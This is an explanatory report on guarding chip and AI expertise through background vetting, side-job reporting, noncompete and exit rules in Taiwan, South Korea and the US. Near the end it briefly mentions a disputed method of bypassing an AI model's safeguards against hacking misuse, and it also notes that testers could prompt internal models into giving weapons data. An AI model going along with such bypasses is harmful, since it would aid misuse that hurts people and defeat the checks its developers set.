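# Securing AI and chip expertise: background disclosure, side-job reporting and noncompete rules

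## Why expertise is guarded as well as files and chips

A talent security regime is a set of rules that guards sensitive technology by regulating the people who understand it. Most of these people are chip engineers and, more recently, researchers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Depending on the country and the employer, they may have to disclose past work and foreign ties before getting access, declare second jobs, wait before joining a competitor, or ask officials for permission to travel abroad. These rules supplement export controls, which restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines, and ordinary computer security, which keeps strangers out of a firm's files.

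Governments and companies are paying more attention to security risks involving people. In July 2026, former US officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). *From free flow to tight control* (DIGITIMES, 2026), a trade-press commentary published the next month, noted that Taiwanese investigators were looking into 17 companies over illegal recruitment of tech workers, and that China was preparing to tighten exit controls (rules that let officials refuse a person's travel abroad) on key technical staff. The frontier AI lab Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*).

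The reason for regulating people at all is know-how, the skill and knowledge they carry in their heads rather than in files, devices or models. A firm can lock up a file or a machine, but employees take their know-how with them when they go home.

### What the documents leave out

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on knowledge sharing inside organisations, lists the kinds of knowledge this covers at work: the reasons behind a design decision, the memory of what failed last time, and the rules of thumb that nobody writes down.

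Chipmaking depends heavily on this sort of knowledge. A factory turns a silicon wafer into chips through hundreds of steps, and nearly half of them use plasmas, electrically charged gases that cut or deposit material. For each step, an engineer has to find a recipe, a combination of pressure, power, gas flows, temperature and other settings that produces the right shape. *DANA* (2024), a paper that uses etching as a test case for AI agents, points out that a poor recipe erodes masks and distorts patterns, which lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. Because each trial on a real wafer costs more than a thousand dollars, engineers test perhaps a hundred combinations out of what may be many trillions.

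Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) measured the value of this experience in dollars in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*. Working at the toolmaker Lam Research, they simulated a single etch step and asked engineers to hit a target profile as cheaply as they could. All six professional engineers had doctorates in the physical sciences. Three had more than seven years on the job and three had less than one, and the seniors spent roughly half as much as the juniors for the same progress. The best engineer finished at $105,000. The sample is small, but another result from the study is stronger evidence. Random guessing across the machine's full range met the target about once in 35,000 tries, while guessing within the narrower range chosen by the winning engineer succeeded 0.27% of the time, about ninety times as often.

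That narrower range is a short list of numbers that would fit on an index card. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reprints the limits. For example, senior engineers kept the chamber pressure between 12 and 30 millitorr on a tool that runs from 5 to 120. Anyone who had the list could skip most of the search.

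A real factory is harder than the simulation. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) uses yield data from five plants to show how random variation in a process can confound engineers' experiments, so part of the skill is judging which results to believe. Manuals pass on only some of this skill. DevelopSense's *tacit knowledge transfer makes the news* (2023), a blog post on a Guardian column about moving chip production from Taiwan to the United States, relays that documentation did not work well by itself and that people had to share a room and watch each other solve problems. *Knowledge sharing and creation in the semiconductor equipment industry* (Moriya and Benton, 2008) describes sharing key knowledge as arduous and sometimes impossible, even among engineers developing the same product.

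Software is starting to do some of this expert work. Gu and colleagues' program found a working etch recipe in five tries, compared with 84 for a senior engineer. The comparison is loose, because they took the human figure from Kanarik's game and ran their own program in a different simulation, on synthetic data. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tackles lithography, the printing of circuit patterns, where a recipe can run to tens of thousands of lines and the reasons for each change are scattered across engineers, code and logs. Its language model records the lessons from each trial, and in ten trials per case the system cut the average worst placement error on one chip layer from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres. If tools like these spread, more know-how will end up in files, which a firm can lock and log but a thief can take all at once.

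For an AI researcher, the equivalent of the etch recipe is the set-up of a large training run: which text to include, how hard to filter it, how large to make the model and which settings will keep the training stable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how labs could protect such knowledge, gives as one example the choice of how to split a fixed budget of computing power between a bigger model and more data. Research published in 2022 showed that developers had often made their models too large and would do better with more data. A lab that had kept this secret would have had an advantage that any of its staff could give away in one sentence.

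The settings file of a finished training run records the choices that worked, but usually omits the failed experiments that ruled out the alternatives. Those experiments are expensive to repeat. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, put the computing cost of its V3 model's final run at $5.6 million and said that this excluded earlier research and trial experiments. The RAND study also cites an outside estimate of well over $500 million for the company's total hardware spending. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure the cost of failed experiments alone, because hardware serves many purposes. Still, a researcher who remembers the failures can save a new employer some of that cost. This knowledge also matters because better methods can substitute for chips. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

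An etch engineer's feel for a machine may take years to pass on. Some AI insights can be passed on through a brief conversation or an observed screen, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, while others amount to tens of thousands of lines of code. The RAND study found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

### Four routes out

Much of what a firm wants to keep is a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An insider leak is the unauthorised transfer of protected information by someone who has, or had, legitimate access to it. Permission to see information is separate from permission to share it, so a researcher who is allowed to open a file can still leak it. Knowledge leaves a firm by four main routes, not all of which involve a leak.

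The plainest way to take expertise is to copy files. In 2025 the US Justice Department charged an employee of a large technology firm with uploading proprietary technical information before leaving to start a company. Information can also be copied by hand. Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT* reports a South Korean prosecution over handwritten notes on more than 600 process steps, including gas flow ratios, reactor pressures and other settings, which allegedly went to the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Samsung had spent five years and well over a billion dollars on the process. CXMT still had to adjust it to its own tools, and according to prosecutors the company had hired a group of former Samsung staff. TechSpot reports that one of them, an engineer surnamed Jeon, received a seven-year sentence in April 2026 and later testified that CXMT,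 when it started, never planned to do its own research.

An employee can also stay in the job and secretly work for someone else. This might be a start-up the employee owns, a consulting client or a former colleague, as in the Taiwanese case over TSMC process data that reached an engineer at the toolmaker Tokyo Electron. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list bribery, extortion and planting a candidate trained for the post by a foreign intelligence service. These cases are hard to spot because the employee's access looks normal.

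Job changes are by far the most common way for expertise to move between companies, and they are usually lawful. Economists call this "learning by hiring", and *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews evidence that firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from employers who have it. Frontier AI also developed through such moves. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces the intellectual lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which had itself recruited heavily from Google Brain.

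Recruitment by a foreign state can look like an ordinary job change, but with far more money and secrecy. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a Shenzhen laboratory where former ASML engineers built a working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which only that Dutch firm sells. Government documents showed signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit was given an identity card in a false name, then recognised old colleagues who were also using aliases. Reuters' unnamed sources said the copying would have been nearly impossible without these veterans. The project also relied on second-hand parts and about a hundred recent graduates who took machines apart, and it had not yet produced a working chip when the report was published. Courts at home offer limited help once someone has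 left. ASML won $845 million in 2019 against a former engineer who then filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continued to operate in Beijing with state support.

### Trade secrets and a worker's own skill

Trade secret law is the obvious remedy and covers a good deal. A column from the law firm Troutman (2025) explains that a lab's training techniques and its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can both qualify as trade secrets. Protection ends once the information is no longer secret, even if a chatbot revealed it by accident.

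The law usually lets workers take their general skills to a new job. Other competent people in the trade have similar skills, so they are no one firm's secret. And if an employer could own what its staff learned on the job, nobody could leave without starting again in another line of work.

In the case of the index card, the employer can say that the engineer learned to stay between 12 and 30 millitorr by using its wafers and machine time, and that a rival would gladly pay for the number. The engineer can answer that this is just what a good etch engineer knows. Both are more or less right. Carrying the number in memory doesn't settle whose it is, since somebody who memorises 600 steps has still taken the recipe. A habit of changing one setting at a time, however, is plainly skill. Most of what an expert knows lies between these extremes, and the expert may be no better placed than a judge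 to say which parts are skill and which belong to the employer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees might not even recognise that the knowledge they carry is proprietary.

Leaks of expertise are also hard to prove. Elon Musk's company xAI alleged that a former engineer, Xuechen Li, had disclosed its training techniques for the Grok 4 model during a recruiting presentation at OpenAI. The judge dismissed the claim, partly because xAI had not adequately shown that OpenAI knew or had reason to know it was hearing trade secrets, according to *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, a blog post by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. OpenAI then asked for more than a million dollars in legal fees. A firm that sues over a suspected word-of-mouth leak can therefore end up worse off, which helps explain the appeal of rules that apply before anything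 has leaked.

### The control-room comparison

One argument for such rules is that rare expertise is now as vital as critical infrastructure, so access to it should be limited to vetted people in the same way that a utility limits access to a power grid's control room, where one bad actor could black out a city. Gonawela (2026) applies similar thinking to individuals in *The Nvidia Controversy Should Put Corporations on High Alert*, written after Jensen Huang's short-lived resignation as head of the chip designer Nvidia. Gonawela treats protecting key executives, and planning for their sudden departure, as national security issues.

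The comparison holds up fairly well for current employees, because access to model weights can be restricted, like access to a control room. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that the US government already grades posts by the damage their holders could do and scales its checks to match. The article proposes the same for frontier labs, with light screening for most staff and the heaviest for the few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards.

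When a grid operator resigns, the utility can take back the badge and change the passwords, but a chip engineer who resigns keeps the knowledge gained from years of etching. Governments and firms therefore use rules that still apply after people leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some AI innovations confer an advantage for only weeks and others for years, which is a reason to end any restriction once the secret it protects is no longer valuable.

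A lab whose researcher describes a training method to a rival still has the method and may never hear of the leak, whereas everyone notices when sabotage in a control room causes a blackout. That is a reason for caution, because nobody can undo a leak. But the lab has lost a lead that would have lasted only until somebody else found the same thing, and other people may benefit. The RAND study calls it highly contested whether the spread of broad AI improvements is good or bad on balance, while few people would dispute that a blackout is harmful.

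Guarding expertise can also limit the holder's right to earn a living. A utility that refuses someone entry to its control room denies that person one job, but a rule that treats a lithographer's expertise as the protected asset can close off nearly every job the lithographer is qualified for, since so few companies do the work. ASML told Reuters that it cannot control where former employees work, though their confidentiality duties continue. If a government wants such an engineer to stay out of the field for a year, it is hard to see why the engineer should bear the whole cost. The comparison therefore supports checking people before they get access much more strongly than restricting them afterwards.

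### Which tool is meant for which route

The main defences against copying are computer security and compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Most rules aimed at people address the other three routes.

| Tool | What it does | Route it is meant to block |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Marks the technologies, roles or people that fall under special rules | None directly; it sets the reach of the other tools |
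| Background disclosure and vetting | Collects and checks a person's past work, finances, foreign ties and conduct before access | Secret work for another party, including planted candidates |
| Continuous vetting | Repeats automated checks on people who already have access | Secret work that begins after hiring; copying before departure |
| Side-employment reporting | Makes staff declare, or seek approval for, other jobs, investments and affiliations | Secret work for another party |
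| Noncompete clause | Bars a move to a competitor for a set time | Changing jobs |
| Garden leave | Keeps a departing employee on the payroll, idle, until the knowledge has aged | Changing jobs |
| Deemed-export rules | Treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export | Transfer abroad through foreign staff, including later recruitment by a state |
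| Exit controls and limits on foreign employment | Let officials refuse travel or work abroad | Recruitment by a foreign state |

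## Deciding whose expertise is covered

Governments and firms have four main ways to decide who is subject to rules such as vetting and travel restrictions. They can list sensitive technologies and cover whoever works on them, cover people whose work the state pays for, grade jobs by the harm their holders could do, or select specific individuals. Many schemes combine two or more of these tests.

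The choice of test matters most when someone changes jobs. Suppose a designer of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, spends several years on a project that gets 60% of its money from a government agency. At the end of June 2025, she leaves to work on a similar chip at a start-up with only private investors. Her expertise hasn't changed, but the rules may treat her very differently.

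### Taiwan's list and its funding test

Taiwan starts by defining which technologies to protect. In 2022 it amended its National Security Act to give extra protection to trade secrets in "national core key technologies". A technology qualifies if its loss to a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or hostile forces abroad would seriously harm national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. It must also either require control because of treaties, defence needs or the safety of critical infrastructure, or have the potential to make Taiwan a leader or greatly strengthen an important industry. The condition about leadership and industry is broad enough to cover many technologies unrelated to weapons or chips.

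Taiwan's rules for designating national core key technologies, *國家核心關鍵技術認定辦法* (2023), put the National Science and Technology Council, the government's science agency, in charge of a review committee of 21 to 27 people. Its members come from research-funding agencies, public laboratories, the defence, intelligence, police and justice authorities, universities and industry. A ministry that wants to add a technology first puts it to a panel of five to eleven people, mostly outside experts and officials. The committee then decides by majority vote, and the Executive Yuan, the cabinet, announces the result. Companies that hold a listed technology can ask for a change to its entry. The committee has no seat reserved for the engineers whose travel a listing may restrict, but it can invite interested groups to speak.

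The first list, in December 2023, had 22 items. The second batch went out for comment in autumn 2024, and Taipei Times (2024) reported that the council would take expert opinions until mid-November and hold its review by the end of the year. The cabinet announced ten additions on December 31. The law firm Lee and Li translated all 32 items in *The Executive Yuan Publishes Amendment to the List of National Core Key Technologies*. Six are military, and ten concern satellites and rockets. Seven of the eight under the Ministry of Economic Affairs concern chips, including manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below together with the key gases, chemicals and equipment. The rest include quantum bits, battery cells, network defence, fish breeding and greenhouse water management.

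The list has kept growing. In October 2025 a compliance table from the national research academy, Academia Sinica (2025), still cited the December 2024 version, but by November 2026 the list had 42 items. SETN's *黃仁勳情迷女間諜？* (2026) reports that the council proposed that month to add four items, for a total of 46, and change six others, aiming to finish by the end of the year. Epoch Times Taiwan's *國科會擴大核心技術列管* (2026) names low-orbit satellite communications among the additions.

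The second batch added the accelerator designer's field to the list as "High-Performance Chip Design Technology for Artificial Intelligence Computing". Lee and Li's translation gives no figure for "high-performance", so a company with a modest chip might not know whether the item applies. The rules require the responsible ministry to help industry work this out and to review its items every year.

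When Taiwan lists a technology, the criminal penalties for stealing its trade secrets rise, whoever paid for the research. Listing can also require people to get permission before entering mainland China, but only if they work, or recently worked, on projects with enough state money. The second set of rules, *政府機關(構)委託補助出資國家核心關鍵技術計畫認定辦法* (2023), sets the threshold at more than half of a project's budget. The funding agency convenes at least five experts and officials to decide whether the project's results fall under a listed technology, and invites the project leader to explain the work. If the results qualify, the agency must send the immigration authorities the names of the leader and everyone on the project who knows its technical secrets, and tell the people concerned. Coverage therefore depends on a person's role as well as the project's funding, so a bookkeeper who never sees the secrets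 is not reported.

In notes attached to the rules, the drafters explain that Taiwan's constitution protects freedom of movement, so the state has to protect the technology in the least harmful way, and people have to be able to understand and foresee when a restriction will apply to them. For the 50% figure, they cite laws on state-owned enterprises, public procurement and company shareholdings. A threshold borrowed from those laws is easy to check and shows how much the state has at stake in a project, but not how much damage a leak would do.

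For the designer, the process begins in early 2025, since agencies had three months from the December 2024 announcement to review their projects. Once her name is on the roster, she needs permission to enter mainland China. When she leaves her post in June 2025, her category on the roster changes. The National Immigration Agency's official form, *涉及國家核心關鍵技術業務人員…建檔名冊*, has one code for current staff and another for former staff, with a column for the date control ends. Control lasts three years from departure, so hers ends in June 2028.

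Her work at the start-up doesn't extend that date. By the summer of 2028 she may know more of value to a Chinese rival than she did in 2025, but under this rule she can travel without permission. A colleague who has never worked on a subsidised project never needed permission, even though both handle the same listed technology.

Whether someone is covered can also depend on how the agency calculates the state's share of funding. The drafters' notes allow the agency to calculate it for a whole project, a sub-project or a single component. If the state pays for 40% of a large computing project but 70% of the accelerator design work within it, the rule covers the accelerator's designer only if the agency calculates the share for that work separately.

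New listings also apply to past work, because agencies have to check projects that ended less than three years before, as well as current and planned ones. If the designer's project had finished in mid-2023, when her field was on no list, an agency could still have put her on the roster in 2025 and kept her there until mid-2026. That makes sense if the aim is to protect what people remember, but it is harder to reconcile with the drafters' own principle that people should be able to foresee the restriction.

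The biggest gap is at privately funded companies. When the first list appeared, an official said the technology controls were unlikely to hurt TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker (Taipei Times, 2023). TSMC uses older processes in China than in Taiwan. But its engineers in Taiwan work with some of the world's most valuable manufacturing know-how. The travel rule doesn't apply to them if the company pays for most of their project, although it does apply to a fish breeder on a state-funded project that falls under the aquaculture item.

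A security manual for government-funded research covers some of the same researchers. Under the manual, an agency can mark a project as sensitive in the funding contract, and the institution must then control the participants, results and data. The science council told the Taipei Times (2023) that the technology list differs because it carries penalties and also protects products and defence technology. The designer's old project could fall under both the manual and the list, but the manual would not cover her start-up's project because it has no government funding.

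### South Korea's registered companies

South Korea also begins with technology, and its committee of officials and experts was a model for Taiwan's. The main statute, translated by the research centre CSET as *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023), defines a national core technology as one whose leak abroad could harm national security and the economy because of the technology's high value or its industry's growth potential.

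A second category, national strategic technology, is meant to promote industries as well as protect them. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the government designated 17 strategic technologies in June 2023 and added two more, in robotics and defence, in 2025. Companies with these technologies get tax incentives but also take on extra duties. Some technologies fall into both categories, though each category includes some that the other does not.

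An official notice names the technologies, but it can still be unclear whether a particular company has one of them. Companies could ask the industry ministry for a ruling, but for years the ministry could not require them to. They had reason not to ask, because a positive ruling brings controls on exports and foreign takeovers. An amendment passed in December 2024 closed this gap, according to Chambers and Partners. If the ministry thinks that a company, university or institute may hold a core technology, it can order the organisation to apply for a ruling within 30 days, or up to 60 with good cause. An organisation that gets a positive ruling then has 30 days to register. Missing either deadline can bring a fine of up to 10 million won, about $6,800. That is a small sum for a large chipmaker, so the fine is probably less important than the ruling itself, which makes it hard for a company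 to claim later that it didn't know.

Public money plays a smaller part here than in Taiwan, because core technologies are controlled whether or not the state helped pay for the research. If it did, a company needs approval to transfer the technology abroad. If it did not, the company has to file a report. Strategic technologies need approval in both cases. Transfers include technical guidance, long-term staff postings and lectures to a particular institution, if these pass on the technology.

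If the ministry has ruled that the designer's old employer and her start-up both hold a core technology, her move to private funding changes little. The start-up has the same duties to manage its research staff, sign confidentiality agreements and set up protected areas. But if the start-up has never applied for a ruling and the ministry hasn't noticed it, she has taken her know-how to a company with none of those duties. The amendment lets officials correct this once they suspect something, but it doesn't help them find a ten-person company that hasn't yet announced a product.

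If her old employer's chip is a strategic technology, the designer might not be able to change jobs so freely. Shin & Kim list several duties that apply only to this category: designating the specialists who handle the technology, restricting their job changes, requiring confidentiality agreements and following procedures to request information on their border crossings. Taiwan's funding test restricts only her travel, so she can still change employers.

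Shin & Kim don't mention whether an engineer has to consent to becoming a designated specialist. If engineers can refuse, those already thinking of leaving are the most likely to refuse, and the scheme will miss the people it most needs to cover. If they can't, their employer and the ministry can limit their careers without their agreement. Under the core-technology statute, as translated by CSET, companies and public bodies must try to protect researchers from unfair treatment, but a duty to try gives a worker little to rely on in a dispute.

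### Choosing the person or the job

China reportedly selects people directly, according to their value to the country's AI aims. Its planned exit controls, for instance, target key technical staff. This approach requires no published list or funding threshold, so an engineer may learn that she is considered important only when an official rejects a trip. The accelerator designer's move to a private start-up would not in itself change whether she is covered, though officials might take more interest in her if the company did well.

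There is a case for looking at individuals, because recruiters do. Just Security notes that Beijing has pursued leading researchers with no ties to China. Beijing presumably chose them for their skills. A short list of people could include a private engineer whom Taiwan's funding test misses and leave out hundreds of others whose knowledge is ordinary. But the list's accuracy depends entirely on the officials who make it, and a person who doesn't know the criteria can't show that they were wrongly applied.

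Proposals for frontier labs mostly sort jobs into grades instead. The SL5 Task Force's proposed standard includes vetting, monitoring and access controls that get stricter in steps. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the top level on a scale for protecting AI models and is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. Just Security's proposal for labs includes a middle grade, between light screening and the heaviest checks, for people who query unreleased models or test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

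The middle grade exists because people can obtain secret information without opening a secret file. Someone testing a powerful internal model could prompt it to produce weapons-related technical data that nobody at the lab had written down. Grading by job title would miss this risk, because a junior tester may have more dangerous access than a senior manager.

An accelerator designer doesn't fit well into such a scheme. Suppose that both her employers use these three grades. If she tests her chip designs by running an unreleased model, she belongs in the middle grade, and if the work lets her copy the weights, in the highest. If she only draws circuits, she may be in the lowest grade despite years of valuable chip know-how. When she leaves, her old employer cancels her access, which ends her grade there. The start-up gives her a new grade based on what she can access in its systems. State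 funding for either project doesn't affect her grade. Because these grades measure what a person could currently do with an employer's systems, they are useful for vetting but a poor guide to what restrictions should apply after someone leaves.

### Who slips through and who gets caught needlessly

Each test makes its own kind of mistake.

| Boundary | People it tends to miss | People it tends to catch needlessly |
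|---|---|---|
| Technology | Experts in a field that officials have not listed yet | Staff in a listed field who know only what any competent rival knows |
| Public funding | Engineers with the same know-how on private money | Former project staff whose secrets have since become public |
| Job role | Former staff who have lost their access but not their memory | Staff with permissions that they never use |
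| Named individual | Specialists whose worth only their colleagues can see | Well-known figures who no longer do technical work |

Lists of protected technologies are slow to change. In February 2021 Hestia Power, a Taiwanese company that designed silicon carbide chips for power electronics, unexpectedly closed, and its key technology and staff moved to Shanghai. One of its two backers was the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a largely state-funded body. Chuang and Ke, in *Taiwan expands control list on core tech exports to China*, trace Taiwan's tougher laws to this case. But the council left silicon carbide off its first list and added it only at the end of 2024, almost four years after the company closed. The new item covers manufacturing high-voltage devices, so it might still not apply to people who only design them.

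US export law also uses a nationality test, whose errors can affect many more people. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two of its models to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule doesn't cover. Even so, a nationality test covers a large part of the field, most of whom have done nothing suspicious, and misses any American who decides to sell secrets.

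How much these mistakes matter depends on the restrictions that designation brings. If only ten of a hundred engineers know anything sensitive, asking all of them to sign a confidentiality agreement wastes some time, but stopping them all from changing jobs or travelling harms the other ninety. The test should therefore be narrower for heavier restrictions. South Korea partly follows this approach. Only its strategic technology category restricts specialists' job changes, and a third, milder category, advanced technology, requires no export approval and imposes no duty to manage research staff.

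Taiwan could narrow its test with little new administrative work, because its roster already records which technology each person worked on and when. An official could ask which secrets the accelerator designer still holds and how long they will stay valuable, then set the end date accordingly. Asking the same questions about her private-sector colleague would treat the two alike, but it would also bring many more private engineers under review. Officials would have to judge thousands of cases that they now settle quickly by checking a funding percentage.

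## Background disclosure and vetting before access

Once a government or firm has decided which posts are sensitive, it vets what candidates disclose about themselves to decide whom to trust with them. The best-known example is the US security clearance. Few engineers or researchers at private firms hold one, because a clearance gives access to classified government information and most company secrets aren't classified. It also normally requires US citizenship, which rules out many of the people a frontier lab most wants to hire. Still, proposals for vetting lab staff borrow heavily from the clearance process.

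### How a US security clearance works

A government agency or a company with classified contracts must sponsor anyone who applies for a security clearance. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, listing about ten years of addresses and jobs, as well as relatives and their citizenship, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on the form is a federal crime.

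Investigators then check the answers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most of these cases, publishes what it charges other agencies. A Tier 3 investigation, the kind behind a Secret clearance, relies mostly on records. Tier 5, for Top Secret, adds interviews with the candidate and people who know the candidate, which helps explain why it costs 13 times as much. DCSA (2025) set these prices for agencies outside the Defense Department from October 2026:

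| Service | Price per person |
|---|---|
| Tier 3 investigation | $455 |
| Tier 5 investigation | $5,890 |
| Extra coverage abroad, where a case requires it | $990 |
| Standard review for foreign risk | $74 |
| Continuous vetting | $83.40 a year |

The price of a Tier 5 investigation has fluctuated without rising much overall. According to DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources*, it was $5,596 in fiscal year 2018 and $4,435 in 2024. The government customer pays, even when the candidate works for a contractor.

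An official called an adjudicator judges the results against Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD-4, a set of 13 guidelines in force since 2017. They cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computer systems. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can ease it. Heavy debt counts against a candidate, but less so if it came from a divorce or a medical emergency and the candidate has acted responsibly since. A brother in Shanghai raises a foreign-influence concern, which the candidate can ease by showing that the brother's interests are unlikely to conflict with those of the United States. The adjudicator weighs the whole record and must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national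 security.

A contractor's employee who faces refusal gets a written statement of reasons. The employee can answer it, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and take the result to an appeal board. The courts offer little further recourse, because judges have generally declined to review the security judgement itself since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

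Once someone has access, continuous vetting takes over. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2024) heard that it was replacing reinvestigations every five years. DCSA's service searches government and commercial records, runs FBI name checks and has staff follow up alerts. It costs about $7 a month because it is mostly automated, which is also why it detects only things that leave a record, such as an arrest or a bankruptcy. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted by Ma, notes that a recruiter's approach may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app.

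The system is also slow. Jones reports in *Hiring Cleared Talent Away From Another Contractor* that vetting for high-risk positions took 205 days from end to end in the last quarter of 2025, against a target of 75. That number may be unreliable, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 86% of the earlier timeliness statistics it examined were inaccurate. The Defense Department has been building a new computer system for background investigations since 2016, and GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026) called for leadership attention to get it finished. A DCSA official said in June 2026 that AI could cut parts of the process "from months to hours", according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026). For now, a lab that made a researcher wait seven months would probably lose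 them to a rival.

### How private firms vet without clearances

Private firms have a different legal reason to check people. The deemed-export rule treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee as exporting it to the employee's country. An engineer from India who opens a controlled chip-process file in Arizona may therefore need the same permission as a buyer in India.

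In *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (2026), law firm partner Kripa Upadhyay explains that an employer sponsoring a skilled worker for an H-1B visa must certify either that the job needs no export licence or that it will get one before giving the worker access to the technology. Chip fabrication processes and some AI training parameters can require a licence. Civil fines can reach roughly $374,000 or more per violation under the Commerce Department's export rules and over $1.2 million under the rules for military technology. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

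When a licence is needed, the employer applies separately for each person and includes a résumé, which officials assess for the risk of diversion, or the technology reaching someone who shouldn't have it. The employee must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but Just Security points out that there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals.

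Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities manage this with technology control plans, which are written procedures that set out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. An AI lab would have to add to the usual template, because a log of opened files misses whatever a model generates on request. Just Security recommends also logging what staff type into internal models and what the models return.

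For screening, the article points to section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules for military technology. This exemption lets approved foreign companies share technical data with employees from third countries if the employees hold a clearance from the host government or the company screens them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including China. These contacts include regular travel, continuing dealings with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Nationality by itself doesn't bar anyone. A US lab can't use the exemption for its American offices, but it can use the same screening questions.

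The answers need interpretation. Anyone who phones a parent in Beijing every Sunday literally has "continuing contact with nationals". Under the regulation, substantive contacts create a presumption of risk, so an employer who applied the words mechanically would come close to imposing a nationality ban. Useful follow-up questions cover what the parent does for a living, who pays for the trips home and whether anybody there has asked about work.

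Just Security's three grades of access, introduced earlier, would translate into roughly these questions:

| Access | What the person would be asked | What the employer would then do |
|---|---|---|
| Low: most staff | Legal name, citizenship and immigration status | Compare the name with government lists of restricted people and organisations |
| Middle: people who query unreleased models or run cyber and weapons tests | Also travel to countries of concern, continuing contacts there, and business or financial ties | Review the contacts individually, asking follow-up questions where needed |
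| High: the few who could move raw model weights or disable safeguards | Also a detailed questionnaire on relatives, debts, loyalties and past conduct | Judge the answers against factors adapted from SEAD-4, then vet continuously |

DCSA sells its services to government agencies, so a lab can't order them directly, but its prices indicate roughly what vetting might cost. Tier 5 investigations for all 5,000 employees of a large lab would cost about $29 million. Limiting them to the 200 employees with the highest access would reduce the cost to $1.2 million.

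AI labs already do some vetting. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and it has recruited from US intelligence agencies for roles that monitor its own staff (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It told investors in a filing that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities and that it expected more attempts. Checks before access are best suited to this threat, because a false name or an invented degree can be detected before the applicant is hired. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, which checks before access cannot rule out.

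### June 2026: an offer of help and a ban

Within one week in June 2026, the US government offered to help AI companies vet their staff and then cut off one company's foreign staff from that company's best models, regardless of vetting.

On June 5, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and protecting data centres. The memorandum doesn't require the agencies to vet anyone, and it doesn't specify who would run the checks or what would happen to a person who failed.

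The Commerce Department's June 12 letter to Anthropic covering the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Commerce has used such letters fairly often to stop chip sales to specific customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

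In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the government to be concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking, but disputed that the method was serious. No public account suggests that a foreign employee had leaked anything. If the worry was that somebody could trick the model into finding software flaws, an American customer could do that as easily as a Canadian engineer on Anthropic's staff.

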